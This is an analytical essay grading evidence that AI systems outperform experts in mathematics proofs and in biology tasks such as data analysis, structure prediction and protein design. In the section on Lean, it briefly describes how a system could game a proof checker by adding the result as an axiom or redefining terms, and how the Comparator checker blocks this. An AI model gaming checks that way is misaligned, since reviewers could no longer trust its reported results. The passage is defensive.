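On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from one unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The manuscripts include results on 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models ranked as most important.

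The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but had never ruled out any strip of fixed width within that range. The model proved that none is above 7/8. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for the result.

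Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao listed what is usually missing from the evidence on AI and mathematics: the failures, the cost, how much humans guided the work, and how much of a solution was already in the literature.

OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. It published results on about 9 percent of them and counted about 6 percent as fully solved. It published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the real success rate could be higher. OpenAI gave an average cost, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but no figures for individual problems. It did not publish a list of the failures, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results. Zvi (2026) reports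 that most results came from one standard prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. If so, the model had very little human help. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating claims about one-shot solutions as unverified until outsiders can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

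The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one argument, which also undermined two papers that depended on it. It repaired 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals on November 29, and said that about 42 percent of the main results had a full Lean proof, the same share as at the release. It also cites reports that OpenAI had corrected some papers whose errors invalidated their conclusions.

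Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4 percent, but this counts only errors that have been found so far and were serious enough to withdraw a paper. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of those without Lean proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Referees could estimate the rate of serious errors by drawing 60 of the roughly 216 unformalized results at random and checking each one thoroughly. If they found none, the 95 percent upper limit on that rate would be about 5 percent. Nobody appears to have done this. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his specialty, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). However, he was judging their interest and did not choose them at random.

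### What Lean settles and what a reader has to check

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement it proves follows from Lean's basic axioms. A bug is very unlikely to have let an invalid proof through, especially if other checkers accept it too. But the formal statement may not be the one mathematicians meant, even when everyone is honest.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a question by Erdős that uses the word "density" without making clear which technical meaning he intended. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. Both formal proofs are correct, but they don't show which question Erdős was asking.

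A system could also cheat, for example by adding the result as an axiom or by redefining a term to make the statement trivial. Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean, guards against this. It compares the submission with a trusted copy of the statement, including every definition the statement relies on, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. People still have to write or approve the trusted copy.

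The Riemann hypothesis was a fairly easy case in this respect, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, contains a formal statement of it. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he developed with Claude over about six weeks. It has 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

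HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes Sutherland's own checks. He compiled every file and ran three other checkers, one of which took just over three minutes. He also confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof used only the standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

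On December 2 Anthropic published a much shorter proof, with Claude as its named author, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), the paper is five pages long, and Lean and two other checkers accepted its 3,640-line Lean version. Anthropic notes that no automatic check confirms that the formal statement matches the famous problem, so a specialist has to read the statement, which is much less work than reading the proof.

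Lean also does not check a paper's scholarship, so people have to. In 2023, preprints by Per Enflo and by C. W. Neville argued that every such operator does have an invariant subspace. Claude's counterexample means that those arguments must fail somewhere, but its paper does not identify where, and a referee would probably ask for that.

### The case that AI is already best at proving

In July 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that mathematics olympiad contestants spend about 90 minutes on a problem, while good research takes months or years. He also warned that the obstacles might disappear soon, and the proof came 16 months later.

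Progress was fast even within 2026. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In September an OpenAI model solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

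No mathematician has ever solved so many important problems in so many fields in a year. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had never expected to see even the October result on the zeta function in his lifetime, and called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. The claim that AI can prove things no human has managed to prove, at some price and with some human direction, is true and needs no further testing.

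It is harder to establish that one AI system is better than every mathematician at proving theorems. The famous results come from several systems, most of which the public can't use. Alpöge, an expert, steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards a promising approach, although he has acknowledged that Claude far outpaced him near the end. That result therefore shows what an expert and Claude can do together. The Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute about human ideas. According to Infobae, Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, accused OpenAI of using their work, and OpenAI denied it.

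Open problems also favor the AI system, as noted earlier. The best public systems still fail at some proofs that specialists find. With one attempt at each, Astra failed to solve three of First Proof's ten problems in October, all of which had human proofs of 12 pages or less.

A year-long race would be a fairer comparison. A panel would publish a list of open problems on a fixed date, then count how many the AI system and human specialists each solve under the same rules about help. The first race would still favor the system, because people have already solved the problems they find easy. By the second race, the system would have done the same. The unreleased models would probably win by a wide margin, since they can work on thousands of problems at once, and a 6 percent success rate on problems that specialists have failed to solve is very high by human standards. Their chances against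 the leading specialist on a single problem in that person's own subfield are much less certain.

### Checking, writing and choosing what to prove

One part of checking is translating known proofs into Lean, which AI can now do on a scale that people can't match. CafeF reports that Claude wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The other part is finding mistakes in ordinary proofs. Zvi argues that the model behind the October release must be fairly good at this, because otherwise mathematicians would have found many more errors in its papers. This argument is reasonable but indirect, and much of the work has not yet been read closely. A direct test, like the one suggested earlier for code reviewers, would plant errors in a set of proofs and compare how well AI systems and experienced referees find them.

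Opinions of the writing vary. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October papers "AI slop" and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed better citations in the ones he looked at. First Proof's scores also suggest that citations are improving, but nobody has graded published human papers on the same scale. Mathematicians also write badly and miss earlier work, so without that comparison, even a score of seven adequate citations out of ten can't be called worse than human.

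The evidence on posing questions is mostly anecdotal. Srivastava told Moskowitz about a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, one of which was really good. That rate may be poor or normal, but mathematicians seldom write down their bad questions, so there is little to compare it with. Infobae reports that some mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model came up with some of the October problems itself, because they doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the release is also evidence about posing questions. Specialists could then judge those problems alongside questions from recent human papers, without knowing where each came from.

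A panel would find it harder to judge theories, because their value depends on what others do with them over many years. The October paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting primes), and four other papers in the release cite it. But its stated main contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain important new ideas, but Oxford's James Maynard pointed out that no human fully understands it yet (International Business Times Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

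### The grades

Under the three-grade rule, the families stand as follows in early December 2026.

| Task family | Best evidence of a lead over experts | What is missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding proofs | The Riemann hypothesis, the invariant subspace problem and hundreds of other open problems | Specialists attempting the same fresh problems on the same terms | Early sign |
| Checking proofs | A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days | A test with planted errors | Early sign |
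| Exposition and citation | None | Scores for human papers on the same scale | No grade |
| Posing questions | None | A blind comparison with human questions | No grade |
| Building theories | None | Any agreed test, and time | No grade |

Finding proofs is graded only an "early sign" because a long list of AI successes doesn't show how often experts would succeed on the same problems. The grade may seem far too low, and the evidence is much stronger than for any early sign in software. If First Proof or a similar project also tested human experts on the same problems, finding proofs would probably move up a grade soon afterward. First Proof's next round, in January 2027, would be an opportunity to do this.

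Even a confirmed lead in finding proofs might not amount to a lead in a substantial part of mathematics. Suppose a panel gives 10 percent of the weight to checking proofs and 20 percent to exposition and citation together. If it agrees with Abouzaid and colleagues that questions and theories matter at least as much as proofs, finding proofs can get at most half of the remaining 70 percent, or 35 percent. An AI system that led in both finding and checking proofs would then lead in at most 45 percent of the field. A panel that weighted the families by hours worked might well put that share above 50 percent.

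## Biology: applying the standard

Biology tasks fall into five groups: recalling and troubleshooting knowledge, analyzing data, predicting structures, designing experiments and molecules, and laboratory work. AI's record is more uneven here than in software or mathematics. Specialized programs have led at predicting the shapes of single proteins since 2020, a longer and better-documented lead than any in the other two fields. But nobody has shown that an AI system outperforms a skilled biologist at laboratory work.

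### Why the right answer is slow and noisy

A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but a laboratory needs weeks to make and test a newly designed protein, as Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) points out. Learning whether the protein helps patients would take years.

Even then, the answer may change. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that works for some patients and not for others. In 2011 researchers reported a genetic variant that predicted who would respond, and the result held in two groups of patients. A year later, a study of the variant in people at risk of diabetes found no effect. Researchers then pooled data from five groups and concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. If a benchmark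 had used the 2011 finding as its answer key, a system that reasonably doubted the finding would have lost points.

Biologists can also approach the same question in different ways. To find out why metformin fails some patients, one team might compare their genomes and another their gut bacteria. A grader who insists on one method will reject good work. Grading by whether the conclusions match a published study makes the result depend on every choice behind that study.

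Testers can avoid much of this by asking about a fact recorded during data collection, using unpublished experimental results, or making a molecule and measuring what it does.

### BioMysteryBench

In April 2026, Anthropic published BioMysteryBench, a set of 99 questions about bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Specialists took real datasets and asked about facts already known from the data's origin, such as which organ some cells came from, which gene the experimenters had switched off, or which virus had infected a patient. They also had to show that the data contained the answer. The AI system can use any method, install software and consult public databases, and only its final answer is graded.

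Up to five experts attempted each question from scratch. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, which Anthropic calls human-solvable. Anthropic removed four of the others as faulty, which left 23 that no expert had solved. Each model attempted every question five times. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* gives some of the exact scores.

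| | 76 questions that an expert solved | 23 questions that no expert solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, average score | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average score | 77.4% | 23.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, average score | 36.8% | 5.2% |
| Of the questions Opus 4.6 ever solved, share it solved at least four times in five | 86% | 44% |
| Of the questions Opus 4.6 ever solved, share it solved only once or twice | 9% | 44% |

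On the first set, Opus 4.6 usually either had a method that worked or did not. Of the questions it solved on the second set, it got nearly half right only once or twice, so its all-k reliability there is much worse than its average suggests. Mythos Preview was steadier on the first set, where it answered correctly at least four times on 94 percent of the questions it solved, but it showed a similar pattern to Opus 4.6 on the second.

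Anthropic concludes that current models perform on par with human experts and are ahead of them on some tasks. This conclusion is hard to judge because of how Anthropic sorted the questions. By definition, the experts as a group score 100 percent on the first set and zero on the second, and Anthropic does not report any individual expert's score.

Suppose that five experts attempted every question and that all the questions were equally hard. If each expert independently had a 25 percent chance of solving any question, about 76 percent of the questions would be solved by at least one expert (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76), very close to the actual 77 percent. If the experts always succeeded or failed together, each would have scored 77 percent. Mythos Preview averaged about 70 percent over all 99 questions, so its score could be nearly three times a typical expert's or slightly lower, and the best expert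 could be ahead in either case.

The same calculation casts doubt on the label "human-difficult". If each expert had a 25 percent chance of solving each question, all five would fail on about 23 questions through bad luck alone. A sixth expert would solve about a quarter of those, close to Mythos Preview's 30 percent. Real questions differ in difficulty, so some of the 23 are probably hard for anyone, and Anthropic accepts that some may be impossible. But the model's success on them is weak evidence of superhuman ability until a new panel has tried them.

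Newer models have done better. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports an outside rerun from November 5 in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol 80 percent and GPT-6 Astra 79 percent, each averaged over three runs. The error counts imply that Vals AI used 90 of the tasks. Depending on which nine it left out, the experts' pooled score on those 90 would be between 74 and 84 percent. On a single attempt, the leading models do about as well as a panel that gets credit whenever any member succeeds, and they very probably outperform its typical member. Contamination might have raised the models' scores, since Anthropic released the tasks in April. Vals AI also found that models gave most of their wrong answers confidently, which makes it harder for a laboratory to decide which answers to check.

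### Other tests of data analysis

The drug companies Genentech and Roche released a similar benchmark, CompBioBench, at about the same time. Its 100 tasks use synthetic data, or real data with the labels removed or scrambled, so that each has a single right answer. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* reports these scores:

| System | All tasks | Hardest tasks |
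|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 83% | 59% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 49% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 69% |

Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in the published results, scored 78 percent overall. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the apparent decline from Opus 4.6 may be due to chance. The results support Anthropic's finding that models can solve most problems of this kind, but the published scores include no human baseline.

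Models do much worse when the analysis requires more judgment. OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro* (2026) has 129 problems that involve several stages of analysis leading to a scientific or medical decision, and the best score in June was 31.5 percent. Edison Scientific has agents rebuild the analysis behind published papers from the raw data, then compares 138 of the agents' outputs with the originals. By October, Gemini 4 Argon had the best average, 0.523 out of 1. A second team of biologists wouldn't reproduce every output either, so experts would score below 1, but nobody has measured how far below.

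### Written questions about laboratory problems

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, consists of questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. It is a useful example of how to match experts to questions, because each expert answers only a subset suited to their expertise, while the models answer all of them.

Comparing a model with the experts' average can mislead when the experts answer different questions. Suppose one virologist scores 40 percent on questions from an easy specialty and another scores 10 percent on questions from a hard one. A model that scores 30 percent on both sets beats the experts' average of 25 percent but loses to the first expert on that person's own subject. Testers should therefore compare each expert with the model on the questions that the expert answered. Refusals also complicate the comparison. SecureBio, a biosecurity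 organization that runs such tests, reports that some models refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions on two related tests, so their raw scores understated what they knew.

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares 27 models on eight tests. OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as the virologists on the text-only questions of a virology test. The best models also beat the published expert scores on two other tests, one of general biology and one of planning how to copy DNA. But the o3 result covers only a minority of the virology test, because 172 of the full test's 279 questions require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

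A system that is twice as good as the average specialist may still be worse than the best one, and nobody has retested the top scorers. These scores also don't show that the system is better at laboratory work. The person who writes a question about a failed experiment has already noticed the failure and picked out the relevant details. In a laboratory, a biologist has to notice that the cells look wrong, decide which of fifty details could explain it, and carry out the remedy by hand.

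### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow. Researchers have to purify the protein, often crystallize it, and then locate its atoms with X-rays or another method, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains. Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) project has tested whether computers can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

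CASP holds a round every two years. Experimenters tell the organizers about structures they expect to solve soon, the organizers release the sequences, and teams submit predictions before the structures become public. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the parts they judge, then compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2024 more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for more than 150 targets, according to CASP (2026).

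In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 matched the accuracy of experiments on 70 of nearly 100 protein targets, The Decoder reports. Nobody can work out a protein's structure in their head, so the human experts in the contest were the rival teams, many of whom had spent years developing their own methods. Most of them switched to AlphaFold after losing, and by 2022 one leading competitor said "everyone is using AlphaFold", according to Newslanes' *After AlphaFold* (2022).

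| Round | Single proteins | Harder structures |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 matches experiments on most targets | Weaker results |
| 2022 | Modest gains by teams that built on AlphaFold | Large gains for complexes of several proteins |
| 2024 | No target's overall fold missed | Little further progress, and many failures |
| 2026 | First place for a system that combines several prediction programs | The same system also first for protein complexes |

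The lead has held for single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 round, describes the prediction of single-domain folds as nearly solved, though finer details such as irregular sections still cause errors. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of the latest round. The team's system runs several programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidate structures. The rankings show that it beat other programs, but not how accurate it was on the hardest targets.

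AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on evolutionary evidence. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a matching mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species shows which parts are close together. couteiral argues in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that this dependence is the main reason progress has slowed. The explanation fits the structures that remain hard to predict. Viral proteins often have few known relatives, and an antibody has no long shared evolutionary history with the molecule it attacks. CASP calls complexes of this kind a major failure area for current methods. For RNA, a relative of DNA, AI methods in 2024 were usually no better than older ones, and both failed badly when no similar structure was available. Predictions of how drug molecules attach to proteins also often fell short of experimental accuracy.

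People can still improve some predictions. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, find almost no room for improvement in predictions of the overall shape of single proteins, but report that expert guidance still helps with complexes. In Yudkowsky's terms, the programs are close to efficient for single proteins but not for complexes.

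CASP scores predictions against experimental structures, so it can show that a program beats other predictors and matches experiments, but not that it is more accurate than experiments.

The lead also belongs to specialized programs, not general-purpose models. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well 12 coding agents could predict structures from the 2024 round without calling other neural networks. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, scoring 56.9 out of 100 when it could search databases of known proteins and 24.1 when it could not. Where the databases held no similar structure, the agents averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score.

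### Designed molecules

Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein, called the target, so designing a molecule that binds to the target is an early step in developing a drug. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview design small proteins to bind 16 targets. The models received a computing budget, 24 or 48 hours, and a 16,000-word protocol containing an expert's working knowledge. They chose where on each target the proteins should bind, ran publicly available design programs and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured binding without knowing which model had designed them.

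One target gave unusable measurements. On the other 15, 27 percent of the designs bound (354 of 1,320), and the models found at least one binder for 14 targets. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10 to 15 percent. But half of the successful designs came from three targets, so a different selection of targets could have changed the rate considerably. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound, although other researchers have made binders for it.

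The measurements are noisy too. The two laboratories agreed on 89 percent of the designs that both tested, but because most designs fail, they would have agreed on about 62 percent by chance. Testing in two laboratories with different methods is still good practice, and few studies of AI in biology do it.

Six of the targets had featured in open competitions run by Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories.

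| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude's lead is statistically clear on the first four targets but could be due to chance on the last two. However, the entrants included non-experts, and an average over all entries doesn't measure how good the best designer is. The closest comparison with a winner is on RBX1, where Adaptyv Bio remade the winning entry and measured it alongside Claude's top design. Claude's design bound about 12 times as tightly, but Claude had an advantage because its reading list included the results of four of the competitions, RBX1 among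 them.

Adaptyv Bio concludes that Claude matched or surpassed expert designers. Shanehsazzadeh notes that no human experts ran a matching campaign, and does not claim that Claude's designs are better than those an expert would get with the same tools and budget. This caution is justified, because Biohub, a research organization, reports that its own researchers achieved rates of 36 to 88 percent for small binders to five targets, including EGFR, for which Claude achieved 11 percent. The comparison is rough because laboratories define binding differently, but it suggests that specialists with good tools can still be well ahead of Claude on some targets.

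Results from other systems are also mixed. In OpenAI's November study, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes of small binders, while specialized programs supplied sequences and helped choose which to test. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that only 35 of the 322 candidates bound, though at least one bound to each of five targets. GPT-6.2 did better at altering an existing antibody, and 128 of its 182 redesigns still bound.

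Blind rounds like CASP's would be more conclusive than separate studies, and one has begun for antibodies. In the first AIntibody competition, 29 organizations submitted designs against a part of the coronavirus, and the organizers made and tested 511 antibodies under identical conditions. The winner, Aureka (2026), reports that its best design bound about 2,000 times as tightly as the antibody it started from, and better than the best experimental result. This is promising, but it concerns a single, unusually well-studied target and comes from the winner's press release.

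Human designers could also take the same test as the AI. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has a task in which participants study a small set of unpublished measurements and then design sequences that should work better. The company has given the task to 57 leading specialists since 2018 and used it to evaluate Mythos Preview, according to the profile *Dyno Therapeutics*. A human baseline of that size is rare in any field, and adding laboratory tests of the designs would make the comparison even stronger.

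### Laboratory outcomes

Binding is the easiest outcome to measure, but Adaptyv Bio lists several further steps before a binder becomes a medicine. The protein has to remain stable and be practical to manufacture, have the intended effect in living cells, work in more realistic models of the body, and prove safe and effective in patients. A system that leads on binding could fall behind at any later step. Each step is also slower and more expensive than the one before, so the most relevant evidence will arrive last.

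AI systems have started to direct experiments as well as design molecules. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 proposed experiments, an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The cost of producing a protein fell by 40 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* adds that some of the ingredients improved during the same period, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5's decisions. OpenAI also reports that, in a separate project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient.

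Both results are real improvements, but neither shows that GPT-5 outperforms an expert, because the size of an improvement depends on how good the starting method was. For a proper comparison, researchers would give a team of specialists the same starting method, materials and number of rounds, and another laboratory would then repeat both final methods. This would test only the planning of experiments, not the physical work, which people and robots did in every study described here. Nobody has compared an AI-controlled robot with the best technicians on varied laboratory tasks.

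### The grades

Under the three-grade rule, the families stand as follows in early December 2026. Structure prediction has two rows because its results differ so much.

| Task family | Best evidence of a lead over experts | What is missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling and troubleshooting knowledge | o3 twice as good as virologists on written questions | A retest of the best specialists | Early sign |
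| Analyzing data | Models level with a pooled panel on BioMysteryBench | Scores for individual experts, on fresh questions | Early sign |
| Predicting structures: single proteins | Ahead in every CASP round since 2020 | A test that could show predictions surpassing experiments | Sustained superiority |
| Predicting structures: complexes, RNA and drug binding | Large gains for protein complexes in 2022 | Reliable results on immune complexes and RNA | Early sign |
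| Designing experiments and molecules | More binders than competition entrants on four of six targets | A matched campaign by leading designers | Early sign |
| Laboratory work | None | Any direct comparison with skilled technicians | No grade |

AlphaFold and the programs built on it, as a group, earn the top grade for single proteins. That grade requires two independent evaluators, and a single organization runs CASP. But outside assessors judge the entries, and the correct structures come from many laboratories with no stake in the predictions, so counting CASP as two evaluators is reasonable, if slightly generous.

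Single-protein prediction is a small part of biology. Suppose a panel assigns it 3 percent of the field's weight, and assigns 2 percent to predicting other structures, 10 percent to knowledge, 25 percent to data analysis, 20 percent to design and 40 percent to laboratory work. AI systems would then have shown sustained superiority in 3 percent of the field. If later tests confirmed the early signs of superiority in knowledge, data analysis and design, that share would rise to 58 percent. An AI system could therefore outperform the best experts in a substantial part of biology without being able to do any laboratory work.
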